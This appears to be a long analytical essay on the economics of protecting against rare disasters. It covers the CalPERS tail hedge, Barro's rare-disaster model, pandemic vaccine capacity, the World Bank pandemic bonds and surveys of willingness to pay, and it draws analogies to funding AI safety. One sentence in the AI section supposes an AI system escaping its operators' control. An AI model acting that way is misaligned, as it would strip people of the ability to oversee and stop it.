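CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, began looking for a crash hedge in 2016, when its losses from 2008 were still a painful memory. In August 2017 it hired Universa and a smaller firm, LongTail Alpha. The hedge worked as intended when markets fell in February 2018, and CalPERS expanded it. Ben Meng became chief investment officer in January 2019 and ordered a review. According to BloombergQuint's *Calpers Missed a $1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge* (2020), some of his staff argued for keeping the hedge, but CalPERS gave Universa notice in October 2019. Universa's position was gone by January 2020.

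Stocks started to crash the next month. The Universa hedge would have paid more than $1 billion. LongTail's contract ran until the end of March, so CalPERS still collected on it. Institutional Investor put the payment at $150 million to $175 million, and BloombergQuint at several hundred million.

Meng defended the decision in CalPERS's *Investment Committee Open Session* (2020) that April. He said that option hedges cost 3% to 5% a year of the amount they protect, more than half the return CalPERS expected from its stocks, and that the options market was too small to protect much of a fund that large. CalPERS had instead moved 15% of its money into a different selection of stocks and 10% into long-term government bonds, which Meng said had reduced its losses in the crash by more than $11 billion. He said he would have dropped the hedge even if he had known the crash was coming, because betting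 directly against stocks would have been cheaper.

The $11 billion isn't comparable with the missed $1 billion, because it came from a quarter of the entire fund, while the hedge protected only about $5 billion. Meng's argument about cost is stronger. At 3% to 5% a year, protecting $5 billion would cost $150 million to $250 million. The hedge would need a $1 billion payout about once every four to seven years to break even, although LongTail's payments and gains in smaller falls would help. The decision was very badly timed, but it may have been reasonable given what CalPERS knew in 2019.

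How CalPERS reached the decision is more worrying. Institutional Investor's sources said the fund had compared the hedge with its general benchmark and treated the yearly cost like a management fee. By that standard, a crash hedge looks like a failure in every year without a crash. Reversing the decision later is also expensive. MSCI found that by late April 2020, option prices implied a one-in-six chance that stocks would fall another 20% within three months. That was about five times as high as at the start of the year, so new protection cost much more. Public programmes have a similar problem, as pandemic budgets often lapse when there has been no recent outbreak.

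### What would a society pay to avoid economic disasters?

Some economists have tried to estimate from market prices how much societies fear disasters. They start with the *equity premium*, the extra return investors earn on stocks over safe government debt. In 11 rich countries, stocks returned about 6.5 percentage points a year more than government bills from 1880 to 2005. Ordinary recessions seem too mild to justify such a large premium. In 1988 the economist Thomas Rietz suggested that investors demand it because stocks could collapse in a rare economic disaster, just when people most need money.

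Barro (2007) built a model on this idea in *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs*. He had earlier argued that economists resisted the idea because they thought it required unrealistically frequent and severe disasters, so he measured how frequent and severe disasters had been. He counted every case in which a country's GDP per person fell by at least 15% over consecutive years. He found 60 cases in 35 countries during the twentieth century, a yearly probability of 1.7% per country. The average fall was 29% and the largest was 64%.

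In the model, GDP grows at a steady rate with small random fluctuations. Each year there is also a probability *p* of a disaster that permanently destroys a fraction *b* of GDP. The equity premium is then

γσ² + p × [E(1 − b)^(−γ) − E(1 − b)^(1−γ) − E(b)].

Here E means the average over the disasters, σ is the size of ordinary fluctuations (0.02), and γ measures risk aversion. When someone's consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes worth twice as much to them if γ is 1, as with the logarithm used earlier, and 16 times as much if γ is 4. With a γ of 4 and Barro's disasters, the formula gives 0.0016 + 0.017 × (7.69 − 4.05 − 0.29), or about 5.9%. Ordinary fluctuations account for less than 0.2 percentage points of this, and disasters for the rest.

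Barro then used the same model to calculate that, at a γ of 4, people would accept a GDP 24% lower every year in return for removing all risk of disaster. They would give up only 1.6% to remove ordinary fluctuations. This calculation holds average growth constant, so the 24% reflects only people's dislike of the risk. If growth also rises because disasters no longer interrupt it, the figure is 32.5%. Reducing the probability of disaster by a tenth, from 1.7% to 1.53%, would be worth about 2.6% of GDP a year, before counting any effect on growth.

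These figures depend heavily on γ:

| Risk aversion (γ) | Equity premium in the model | Share of GDP people would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.9% | 24.0% |
| 3.5 | 3.9% | 16.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 4.6% |

Barro rejects the lower values because they predict a much smaller equity premium than investors have earned. That reasoning assumes that fear of disasters explains nearly all of the premium. If something else explains part of it, such as the cost of trading stocks in earlier decades, people may be less risk-averse than the model implies, which would make the 24% too high.

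Barro's assumption that disasters do permanent damage also raises the estimate. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, a later paper he co-wrote, tested this assumption with data on consumption in 24 countries over more than 100 years. It found that countries eventually recovered about half of what they had lost. Allowing for recovery made the equity premium in the paper's model substantially smaller, and it should reduce willingness to pay as well.

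The evidence is also weaker than the count of 60 disasters suggests. The two world wars and the Great Depression account for 47 of them, so the 1.7% depends mostly on how often events like these occur, and a century of data is too little to determine that.

With a γ of 4, an extra dollar is worth almost eight times as much after consumption has fallen by 40%. People with such preferences should be willing to lose a lot of money, on average, on anything that pays out in a crash. Yet Dew-Becker and Giglio found that synthetic options lost nothing beyond the effect of their exposure to stocks. This evidence isn't decisive, because stocks can crash without an economic disaster, as they did in 1987. But it makes estimates based on old put prices risky to rely on, and it gives some reason to doubt the highest values of γ.

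Barro's estimate counts only lost consumption, so it is too low in that it omits deaths and injuries. But it covers every kind of economic disaster, including wars and depressions. Only the part of the 24% that corresponds to disasters caused by AI applies to AI safety, and no programme could remove even that part completely.

### Why safety spending is not a put

A put pays cash after a crash but does nothing to prevent one. AI safety spending is meant to make a catastrophe less likely and pays no cash if one happens anyway, so the record of puts can't show whether safety spending is worth its cost.

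Sellers of puts want to make a profit, so buyers should expect to lose money on average. Prevention has no seller on the other side, so it can save more than it costs. Whether it does depends on how much the spending reduces the danger, which the price of puts doesn't measure.

The investor who holds fewer stocks is a closer comparison. In MSCI's simulation, the mix of stocks and cash beat the hedged portfolio because the investor took less risk to begin with. For AI, taking less risk might mean building or releasing the most dangerous systems more slowly and giving up some of their benefits for a while.

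CalPERS's experience is still relevant because a safety programme would also have to survive many years in which it seemed to achieve nothing. Its budget would be even harder to defend. After the 2020 crash, anyone could calculate what the missing hedge would have paid, but if a safety programme prevents a catastrophe, critics can say there was never any danger.

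## What does pandemic preparedness cost, and what does it return?

Pandemic preparedness is the public programme that most resembles a standing hedge, because governments pay every year for laboratories, stockpiles and factories that they may not need for decades. Economists have used the long historical record of epidemics to estimate how much this spending saves.

### What the money buys

Most of the money goes on four things, which fare differently in years without a pandemic.

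| Item | Use in a pandemic | In quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Finds an outbreak while it is still small | Useful anyway, because it also catches ordinary outbreaks |
| Stockpiles | Provide masks, drugs and vaccines before factories catch up | Lose value as supplies expire |
| Idle vaccine capacity | Shortens the wait for enough doses | Wears out, but can make other vaccines if somebody wants them |
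| Research on virus families | Gives scientists a head start on a new virus | Mostly keeps its value, and may lead to vaccines for existing diseases |

Surveillance is the easiest preparedness spending to justify in a year without a pandemic. *Pandemic bonds* (Jonas, 2019) cites World Bank analyses in which basic human and veterinary health systems in poor countries returned 25% to 88% a year.

Because related viruses share features, scientists can develop a prototype vaccine for one member of a virus family and adapt it if a dangerous relative appears. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, attributes much of the speed of the Covid-19 vaccines to decades of earlier work on coronaviruses and mRNA. But many known viruses still have no vaccine. By mid-September 2026, an epidemic of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the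 best-known Ebola virus, had killed more than 3,500 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. There was no licensed vaccine for it, according to *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) by CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics.

Idle vaccine capacity is the hardest item to maintain. At their peak, factories made 580 million doses of mRNA Covid-19 vaccine a month, according to *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023). At that rate, making two doses for 70% of the world's people would take more than a year and a half, but companies began closing some of this capacity in 2022, when demand fell. Reserve factories can also fail when governments need them. The American company Emergent BioSolutions had a contract to keep capacity in reserve, but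 contamination spoiled its production of a Covid-19 vaccine. Glennerster and colleagues therefore want reserve factories to make other vaccines between pandemics, which would show that the factories work.

Private companies have little reason to build pandemic vaccine capacity themselves. Covid-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while in early 2021 the capacity to vaccinate one more person a year was worth about $5,800 to society. Most of that value went to people who avoided infection or could return to work, and the manufacturer could not charge them for it. Public pressure also keeps prices low during a pandemic. These limits on profit don't reduce the capacity's value to a government.

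### What do pandemics cost in an average year?

The average annual loss from pandemics is high because a few of them are enormous. *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) estimates that influenza pandemics will kill an average of 720,000 people a year. It puts the total loss at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of the world's income. The loss ranges from 0.3% of income in high-income countries to 1.6% in lower-middle-income ones.

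Fan and colleagues used the insurance industry's *exceedance curve*, which gives the yearly probability of a pandemic worse than any chosen severity. The area under the curve is the average severity. They fitted the curve to records of flu pandemics since the 1700s and to an insurance model that put the yearly chance of a 1918-scale pandemic at 0.5% to 1%. Their curve has a fat tail. Among very severe pandemics, one ten times as deadly is about a twentieth as likely, so it adds about half as much to the average.

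They then put a price on the deaths using the value of a statistical life. Earlier studies had counted only lost income, which averaged about $80 billion a year. Including deaths made the estimate about six times as large.

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan covered all kinds of epidemic. They used a list of 476 epidemics since 1600 to estimate how often an epidemic, once it starts, becomes very severe. They estimated how often epidemics start from only the last 20 years of that data, to reflect modern medicine. Besides deaths, they counted lost output and the future earnings that pupils lose when schools close. Their main estimate of annual losses is $712 billion, of which deaths account for 73%.

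That figure is a level yearly amount with the same present value as a stream of losses that grows by 1.6% a year as incomes rise. At 2021 incomes, the expected yearly loss in their model is about $427 billion, or 0.45% of world output, slightly below Fan and colleagues' share. The conversion to a level amount also explains their most alarming result, a loss of $2.1 trillion a year, which comes from lowering the discount rate from 4% to 2%. The lower rate gives more weight to the distant future but leaves the danger in any given year unchanged.

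Glennerster and colleagues also leave out any pandemic deadlier than the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu, because their data provide little information about worse ones. Removing this limit raises the $712 billion to almost $1.5 trillion. More than half of the expected loss would then come from pandemics worse than any in their records.

Estimates of how often a pandemic like Covid-19 occurs differ by a factor of three to six, even when they use centuries of data. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan put the chance at about 1% a year. Their formula gives that result for a pandemic that kills 0.32 people per 1,000 each year, but the 21.3 million Covid-19 deaths they list work out at about 0.9 per 1,000 a year. At that severity, the formula gives about 0.5%. Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite a forecast of three such pandemics a century, or about 3% a year.

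### What would advance vaccine capacity return?

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan propose building enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months of a new pandemic. The programme would reach 70% about seven months sooner than a world that also rushes to make vaccines but starts building factories only when the pandemic arrives.

The programme pays off if there is a pandemic at least half as severe as Covid-19. Their formula gives this a yearly chance of about 1.54%. With that figure, the extra cost works out as follows:

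- Building the capacity costs $60 billion. The model assumes that vaccine makers will rent it between pandemics and that the rent will cover 70% of the cost, which leaves $18 billion.
- Replacing the 8% that wears out each year costs $4.8 billion, or $1.44 billion after rent. These payments continue until the pandemic, so their present value is 1.44 ÷ (0.04 + 0.0154), or about $26 billion.
- The programme saves $32 billion of rushed construction during the pandemic. The present value of that saving is 32 × 0.0154 ÷ (0.04 + 0.0154), or about $9 billion.

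The extra cost is therefore 18 + 26 − 9, or $35 billion.

The benefit is the harm that faster vaccination would prevent. The model implies that this would average about $1,386 billion if the pandemic struck immediately. A later pandemic counts for less because of the discount rate, although rising incomes make up for some of the difference. If *p* is the yearly chance of a pandemic, the average over all possible dates is

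1,386 × *p* ÷ (0.024 + 1.016 × *p*).

The 0.024 is the 4% discount rate minus the 1.6% growth in incomes. At 1.54%, the benefit is about $539 billion, so the programme returns about $15 for every extra dollar it costs.

The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities. The second and third columns are in billions of dollars.

| Yearly chance of a pandemic | Benefit | Extra cost | Benefit per dollar | Benefit per dollar with no rent |
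|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09% | 773 | 24 | 32 | 6.8 |
| 1.54% | 539 | 35 | 15 | 3.9 |
| 0.77% | 336 | 43 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.3% | 154 | 49 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 55 | 52 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Halving the probability roughly halves the return. With rental income, the programme breaks even at a yearly probability of about 1 in 1,000, far below all published estimates.

The last column shows how much the return depends on rent. The programme would add 24 billion courses of vaccine a year to what the world normally needs, or about three for every person alive. Most of that capacity would probably be hard to rent out in a year without a pandemic. If none of it were rented, the return would fall from $15 to about $4 per dollar, and the break-even probability would rise to about 1 in 300. The programme would still be worth its cost at a probability of 1.54%, but with less room for error.

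Other assumptions make the estimate too low. It excludes every pandemic after the next one and any pandemic worse than 1918. The model also assumes that vaccines can prevent only half of the remaining harm, because some may fail and some people may refuse them. If vaccines can prevent only 30%, the net gain is still $288 billion.

A government that paid for this programme would probably see no return for a long time. If the chance of a large enough pandemic is 1.54% a year, there is a 73% chance that none will occur in twenty years. By then, governments would have spent about $156 billion, excluding rent. The programme would look as wasteful as CalPERS's hedge did in 2019, even if the calculation behind it was right.

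Countries can benefit from acting before there is a global agreement. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain $61 billion by running its own share of the programme, and Brazil $15 billion. Other countries would benefit too, since a country with its own factories competes less for scarce supplies. These shared benefits give each country some reason to let others pay.

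### What do governments spend?

In 2021, the High Level Independent Panel set up by the G20 group of large economies expected another pandemic within a decade. Its report, *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age*, called for at least $75 billion more in international funding for preparedness over five years, or $15 billion a year. This would at least have doubled spending at the time, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *G20 High Level Independent Panel Releases Report on Financing the Global Commons*.

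The $15 billion is the estimated cost of filling gaps in the system. The panel didn't derive it from the harm the money would prevent, so it can't be compared directly with the vaccine calculation. But $15 billion is about 3.5% of the $427 billion expected loss, so the spending would pay for itself if it reduced average losses by more than that.

The Harvard Kennedy School reported that Covid-19 cost governments 700 times as much as the panel's proposal would. That comparison seems to use the yearly $15 billion, because 700 times $75 billion would be more than half of the world's yearly output. Either way, the cost of a past pandemic doesn't show how much of the next one the money would prevent.

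International spending on pandemics was small before Covid-19. In 2016, the World Bank launched a facility to help the poorest countries respond to outbreaks, and in 2017 it expected the facility to provide more than $500 million over five years. The 2021 comparison implies that total international spending was still at most about $15 billion a year well into the pandemic.

Spending rose during Covid-19, but very unevenly. In 2022, high-income countries spent about $122 per person on preventing, preparing for and responding to pandemics, according to the G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025). Low-income countries spent $3.50, 78% of which came from outside the country, and lower-middle-income countries spent $2.60. The World Bank launched the Pandemic Fund in 2022, and by late 2025 the fund had supported projects in 75 countries. But the panel had wanted a fund that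 raised $10 billion a year, and it concluded that both the fund and total spending had fallen far short.

The United States later withdrew an estimated $11.4 billion in pandemic response funds from states and local communities between January 2025 and December 2026, according to Abramsky (2026) in *Experts Sound the Alarm*. Response funds can also pay for work on the current disease, so the loss to preparedness may be smaller.

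American health agencies say they need $53.3 billion over three years, compared with $20 billion if funding stays flat. *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the budget the agencies published in July 2026. In 2026, the agency that develops emergency drugs and vaccines received $1.8 billion, and the national stockpile received $750 million.

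Those two budgets total about $2.6 billion. If countries paid for Glennerster and colleagues' programme in proportion to their populations, the United States' share of the initial cost would be about $2.5 billion. The full $53.3 billion request is harder to judge because it also covers chemical and nuclear threats, and one expert told CIDRAP that it lacks a coherent plan.

New international pledges are modest. In September 2026, Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom pledged $240 million towards CEPI's plan for 2027 to 2031 (CEPI, 2026). Spread over five years, that is $48 million a year, or about 0.3% of the yearly increase the G20 panel asked for.

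### Does funding fall as memory fades?

Many people in public health describe a cycle in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest afterwards. Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, called it a "cycle of panic and neglect" in 2017. Fan and colleagues suggest that malaria control follows a similar pattern. As programmes succeed, the disease becomes less visible, and some governments may cut the programmes too early.

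The years since Covid-19 partly fit this story. Companies closed vaccine factories within two years of building them, and the G20 panel reported in 2025 that the world had become distracted. But preparedness budgets could have fallen even if everybody remembered Covid-19 clearly, because rich countries were cutting most kinds of foreign aid, many poorer countries faced higher interest payments, and conflict pushed money towards defence.

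American politics doesn't follow a simple cycle either. President Trump asked Congress for deep cuts to health agencies in 2025, and Congress refused. He has asked again for 2027, and Faust expects Congress to refuse again (*The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again*, 2026). This repeated dispute suggests that the country hasn't simply forgotten the pandemic. Critics were still objecting to cuts in preparedness during the 2026 Ebola epidemic, so even an active outbreak doesn't guarantee funding.

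The evidence supports the narrower claim that governments find money for new programmes during a crisis, and that those programmes are vulnerable afterwards because they compete with needs voters can see. The cause of a cut may be fading memory, tighter budgets or a change of government, and a programme that needs steady funding for decades has to survive all three.

To protect funding for pandemic preparedness, health officials and drug companies at the World Health Summit in October 2026 urged governments to treat preparedness as "biodefence" and pay for it as part of national security (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). Defence budgets already pay for equipment that governments hope never to use. The drug companies have an interest in this argument because they would sell many of the products.

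### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

Donors had been slow to raise money for the 2014 Ebola crisis, so the World Bank designed an insurance facility that would pay automatically. In summer 2017 it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged $105 million of similar contracts called swaps. The bonds worked like the catastrophe bonds that insurers use against hurricanes, but donor governments paid the premiums and any payout would go to poor countries.

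The bonds offered two classes of cover. The World Bank (2017) gives the coupon, or yearly interest, and Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112* gives the expected loss. LIBOR was then the standard interest rate for lending between banks.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds and swaps | $275 million | $150 million |
| Diseases | Flu, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and related viruses, three other fevers |
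| Coupon | LIBOR + 6.5% | LIBOR + 11.1% |
| Expected loss per year | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Share paid out for Covid-19 | 16.67% | 100% |

Investors received about 1.8 times the expected loss on class A and 1.4 times on class B. Both multiples are below the 2026 average of 2.29 for new catastrophe bonds, even though nobody had sold a pandemic bond before and only one company had modelled the risk. Strong demand had pushed the price down. One broker's chief executive said the bonds' risk was unrelated to investors' other risks. That turned out to be wrong in March 2020, when Covid-19 also crashed the stock market. The low price is further evidence that investors don't always charge heavily for ambiguity.

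The first test was an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that began in 2018. By June 2019 it had killed almost 1,400 people, enough to meet the death threshold for a 60% payout from class B. But the contract also had conditions on international spread and growth in cases, and the bonds never paid out for this outbreak. A separate cash fund, which had no such conditions, gave $61.4 million to fight this outbreak and an earlier one.

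The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for Covid-19. At least 12 weeks had to pass after the outbreak began. There had to be at least 250 cases and 250 deaths in countries that could borrow from the Bank, with at least 20 deaths in each of two countries. Confirmed cases had to exceed 20% of the total, and cases had to be growing exponentially.

By late February 2020, before the 12 weeks were over, the virus had killed more than 2,700 people, nearly all of them in China, and Iran had reported 26 deaths. In early April, the company that checked the conditions found that cases were not growing fast enough, perhaps because the count included China, where the outbreak was slowing. On April 17, the company announced that a second check had found that growth met the condition on March 31. Ten days later, the facility divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, about $3 million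 each, and the last of the money arrived by the end of September.

Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, so they got back almost twice what they spent, partly through luck. If the swaps carried the same risk as the bonds, the expected payout over three years was about $64 million, so donors paid a loading of about 67% above the expected payout. The World Bank didn't renew the cover when it ended in July 2020.

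Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued that the Bank had made the bonds attractive to investors by making a payout less likely. GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* agreed that the design was bad, but defended the wider market in such securities. A low chance of payout also makes cover cheaper, so it isn't a flaw in itself. The more serious problem was timing. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) recounts that Kim had hoped the facility would stop outbreaks early. But investors needed clear proof of a disaster before they gave up their money, and by the time an outbreak provides that proof, it has usually spread too far to contain.

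Money that arrives during a pandemic also buys less. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan assume that a world without advance capacity could obtain at most 4.5 billion courses of vaccine a year in an emergency, however much it spent. Reaching their target would take more than 11 billion. A country that receives a payout must still compete with others for masks and vaccines, unless it already has its own stockpile or factory. The facility's rules made its payouts even less useful, because countries could not spend them on preparation and an affected country's neighbours received nothing until the disease reached them.

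The World Bank is working on a "Day Zero" framework that would let countries borrow or receive money for vaccines and treatments at the first warning signs, according to *UK Pledges Up to £100 Million to CEPI* (2026). This should help with the delay, but not with the shortage unless somebody has already built the factories.

### What carries over to AI safety?

A government that can't agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe can still use a break-even calculation to work out how likely one would have to be for a programme to pay for itself. The vaccine programme breaks even at a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 300 without rent. All the main estimates are higher, so officials don't have to decide which one is right.

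The lesson about timing also applies to AI. If an AI system escaped its operators' control, a government could release money within days, but it couldn't quickly train experts or test ways of shutting systems down, so it would need to have done both beforehand. A safety programme would also be easier to keep if, like disease surveillance, it was useful in years without an emergency. Better security at AI companies, for example, protects against ordinary theft as well as the theft of a dangerous model.

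Pandemic probabilities can't be applied to AI. Researchers have data on hundreds of epidemics and still disagree severalfold about how often to expect another Covid-19. There has never been an AI catastrophe, so any yearly probability comes from judgement. In the vaccine example, lowering the probability from 3.09% to 0.1% cuts the return from $32 to about $1 per dollar spent. Forecasts of AI catastrophe cover a much wider range than that, so forecasters could disagree about whether the same programme is excellent or worthless.

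The estimates of effectiveness don't carry over to AI either. Vaccines have a track record, and economists can estimate how many months an extra vaccine factory would save, but nobody has comparable evidence on how much a year of AI safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. A break-even calculation for AI therefore has two unknowns, and a government unsure of both can get almost any answer, depending on the values it assumes.

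Engineered pandemics fall between the two cases. The G20 panel warned in 2025 that AI, combined with advances in making DNA, had lowered the technical barriers to engineering dangerous viruses. No one can tell from the historical record how much this adds to the risk. But extra vaccine capacity could help against both natural and engineered viruses. The natural risk alone seems large enough to justify the cost, so a government can build that capacity without first estimating how likely an attack is.

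## What will people pay to avoid a small chance of disaster?

The pandemic calculations needed a price for each death avoided, and so would any calculation for AI. Economists prefer to infer such prices from the people at risk, using the insurance people buy, their survey answers, and the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. These sources often give different prices, partly because many people either ignore a small probability or worry about it so much that its exact size hardly matters to them.

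### Paying nothing, or paying far too much

In a laboratory, researchers can set the probability of a loss, so they know the fair premium exactly. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except 1%, where people split into those who bid nothing and those who bid much more than the fair premium of 4 cents.

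People may not think hard about losing $4, so the researchers raised the loss to $40. The bids split in the same way, and the split lasted through 50 rounds of practice. That seems to rule out unfamiliarity with the task as the cause, but the practice may have taught people very little. Someone who faces a 1% chance of loss in each of 50 rounds has a 61% chance of never suffering one, so a person who always bid zero could easily conclude that this was the right choice.

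Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, used large stakes and very small probabilities. Again, many participants would pay nothing, while many others offered surprisingly large sums. Some participants knew the exact probability, and others had only an ambiguous one. When the probability was ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay, and those willing to pay offered more. Ambiguity therefore raises what insurance buyers will pay, just as it raises the premiums that actuaries and underwriters set.

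However, people's offers barely changed when Schade and colleagues made the ambiguous probability of loss 1,000 times higher. The offers depended much more on how worried people felt than on how likely they thought the loss was.

This makes it impossible to derive a sensible loading from the results. Suppose someone would pay $50 to insure $10,000, whether the chance of losing it is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100. The fair premium is 10 cents in the first case and $100 in the second, so $50 is either 500 times the fair premium or half of it. A researcher who tested only one of these probabilities would conclude that people greatly overpay for protection if it was the smaller one, or that they underpay if it was the larger.

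Averages are also hard to use when bids are split between zero and large amounts. If six people out of ten would pay nothing to remove an expected loss of $10 and the other four would pay $50 each, the average is $20. A cost-benefit analysis adds up what everyone would pay, so it would support spending up to twice the expected loss, but in a referendum six out of ten would vote against spending anything.

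### Why so many homeowners skip flood insurance

Outside the laboratory, people also turn down protection, even at a subsidised price. Wagner (2022), in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, found that fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk American flood zones buy flood insurance, although premiums are two thirds of the cost of insuring them. An owner with expected claims of $900 a year would pay about $600. An owner who cared only about average losses should accept that offer, and a risk-averse owner has even more reason to accept it.

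Wagner found no sign that owners refuse flood insurance because they know their house is safer than the insurer thinks. Their choices varied with visible differences in how well a house was adapted to floods, but not with private information about its risk.

Some owners have a better excuse for not insuring, which is that they wouldn't bear the whole loss. *Understanding the Role of Home Equity in Flood Insurance Demand*, a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, used the housing boom and bust of the 2000s and early 2010s to separate the effect of home equity from that of income and flood risk. It concludes that the option to default on a mortgage deters people from insuring. An owner with $20,000 of equity in a $300,000 house may be able to walk away after a flood and leave most of the damage to the lender. The AI developer with $20 billion of assets and a possible $50 billion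 of damage was in a similar position.

A government can't justify going without protection because a lender would bear the loss, since the lender's loss is still a loss to the country. When people refuse insurance for other reasons, the government could respect that as a preference or correct for it as a mistake. A mistake seems more likely when the insurance costs less than their expected claims and they can't pass the loss to somebody else.

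The way an insurer describes a risk may change how much people will pay to avoid it. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) studied the effect of presenting a probability over many years instead of one in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*. A 1% yearly chance of a flood sounds negligible, but over a 30-year mortgage the chance of at least one flood is 26%. Similarly, a 0.2% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is about 4% over twenty years. If people would pay more after hearing the multi-year figure, their first answer depended partly on how the risk was worded.

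### Protection that may fail

The experiments above offered insurance that was certain to pay out. AI safety spending has no such guarantee, since a research programme may find nothing useful or a safeguard may not work on the system where it is needed.

Zimmer, Gründl and colleagues (2014), in *An incentive-compatible experiment on probabilistic insurance*, tested how buyers react to protection that may fail. They asked 181 people in Germany, most of them students, to imagine inheriting a coin collection worth €800, with a 5% chance that a thief would take it. Participants stated the most they would pay for each of four insurance contracts, which differed only in the probability that the insurer would default (fail to pay a valid claim).

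One participant, chosen at random, would really receive the €800 and face the risk of theft. To encourage honest answers, the researchers had sealed a price for each contract in an envelope. A participant who offered at least that much would buy the contract at the sealed price, so offering less than it was worth to them could only make them miss a contract worth buying.

The results below leave out 13 people who wanted no insurance at all.

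| Chance of default | Fair premium | Median offer | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €40.00 | €54 | €92 |
| 1% | €39.60 | €49 | €69 |
| 2% | €39.20 | €40 | €57 |
| 3% | €38.80 | €29 | €46 |

Of the participants, 71% offered at least the fair premium for the contract that was certain to pay. When the contract had a 3% chance of default, half would not pay the fair premium. The median offer fell by 46%, compared with a 3% fall in the fair premium.

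The exact sizes may not be reliable, because each participant had less than a 1% chance of being the one whose decision counted. Participants also saw all four contracts on one screen, which probably made them focus more on the default risk than they would when buying a single policy.

Earlier surveys found an even stronger reaction. In *Probabilistic Insurance*, Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997) asked 86 Stanford students about a $125,000 house with a 1-in-200 yearly chance of burning down. The median student would pay $700 for ordinary insurance but only $500 if there was a 1% chance that the insurer wouldn't pay a claim. The effect also appeared among 75 money managers, who wanted a 25% discount for a 1% chance of default in a similar question about an international investment.

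Ordinary risk aversion can't explain these discounts. A student whose utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, and who would pay $700 for ordinary insurance, should pay about $693 for the riskier policy. Wakker and colleagues tried twenty utility functions, some of them extremely risk-averse, and none produced a discount of more than 1.4%. They explain the larger discounts with *prospect theory*, which says that people give small probabilities too much weight. A 1% chance of default then feels much larger than 1%, and protection that eliminates a danger seems especially valuable.

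Voters may undervalue AI safety programmes for the same reason that buyers undervalue imperfect insurance. Suppose a programme has a 50% chance of halving a 1% risk of catastrophe and otherwise achieves nothing. On average it lowers the risk to 0.75%, and a government can value it on that basis. A nervous insurance buyer would pay much less for it than for a programme certain to lower the risk to 0.75%.

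Surveys can also mislead in the opposite direction. If a questionnaire asks what people would pay to remove a risk completely, their answers may include a large premium for certainty, which no real programme can provide. Multiplying such an answer by a programme's expected effect would overstate what people would pay for the programme.

### Surveys that ask for a price

There is no market price for a smaller chance of a pandemic, so economists often use *contingent valuation*, in which they describe a benefit to people and ask for the most they would pay for it, perhaps in higher taxes. The method can be applied to almost anything, but the answers often fail a basic test.

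For small risks, somebody who would pay $50 to lower their chance of death by 1 in 100,000 should be willing to pay roughly $500 to lower it by 1 in 10,000. In surveys about both health and the environment, researchers have found that the amounts people say they would pay don't vary enough with the size of the benefit. The EPA describes this as one of the method's most significant conflicts with economic theory.

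If people's answers don't vary with the size of the risk reduction, a survey can support almost any value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose people say they would pay $100 to reduce their risk of death by either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000. The smaller reduction gives a VSL of $10 million and the larger gives $1 million, so the researcher's choice of question in effect determines the result. A survey about AI would have the same problem if households offered equal amounts to lower the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9% and from 1% to 0.5%. Researchers can detect this by showing different reductions to different groups and comparing the answers.

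People may answer this way because they are expressing concern about the problem and haven't tried to work out a price. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay to prevent or remedy 16 threats to health or the environment. The average amounts they offered closely followed other measures of attitude, including ratings of each threat's importance. People also offered somewhat more when humans had caused the harm than when the cause was natural. A survey might therefore find that people would pay more for protection against an engineered virus than against an equally deadly natural one.

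Researchers can use a *discrete choice experiment* to estimate what people would pay without asking them for a price directly. Respondents choose repeatedly between packages that differ in cost and other features, and researchers infer from these choices how much cost people accept for each benefit. Harvard CHDS's *Preparing for Future Pandemics* describes one such experiment by the economist Emily Lancsar, which made people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States weigh lives against the economy. The public was willing to give up between about $5 million and $7 million to avoid one death in a future pandemic, less than half of the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses.

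Lancsar's figures put a price on each death during a pandemic, so a government still has to multiply them by the expected number of deaths, which depends on the probability of a pandemic. If a country had a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill a million people, removing that danger would be worth $50 billion a year at $5 million per death. The experiment can't be used to estimate that probability or how much a laboratory or vaccine factory would reduce the deaths.

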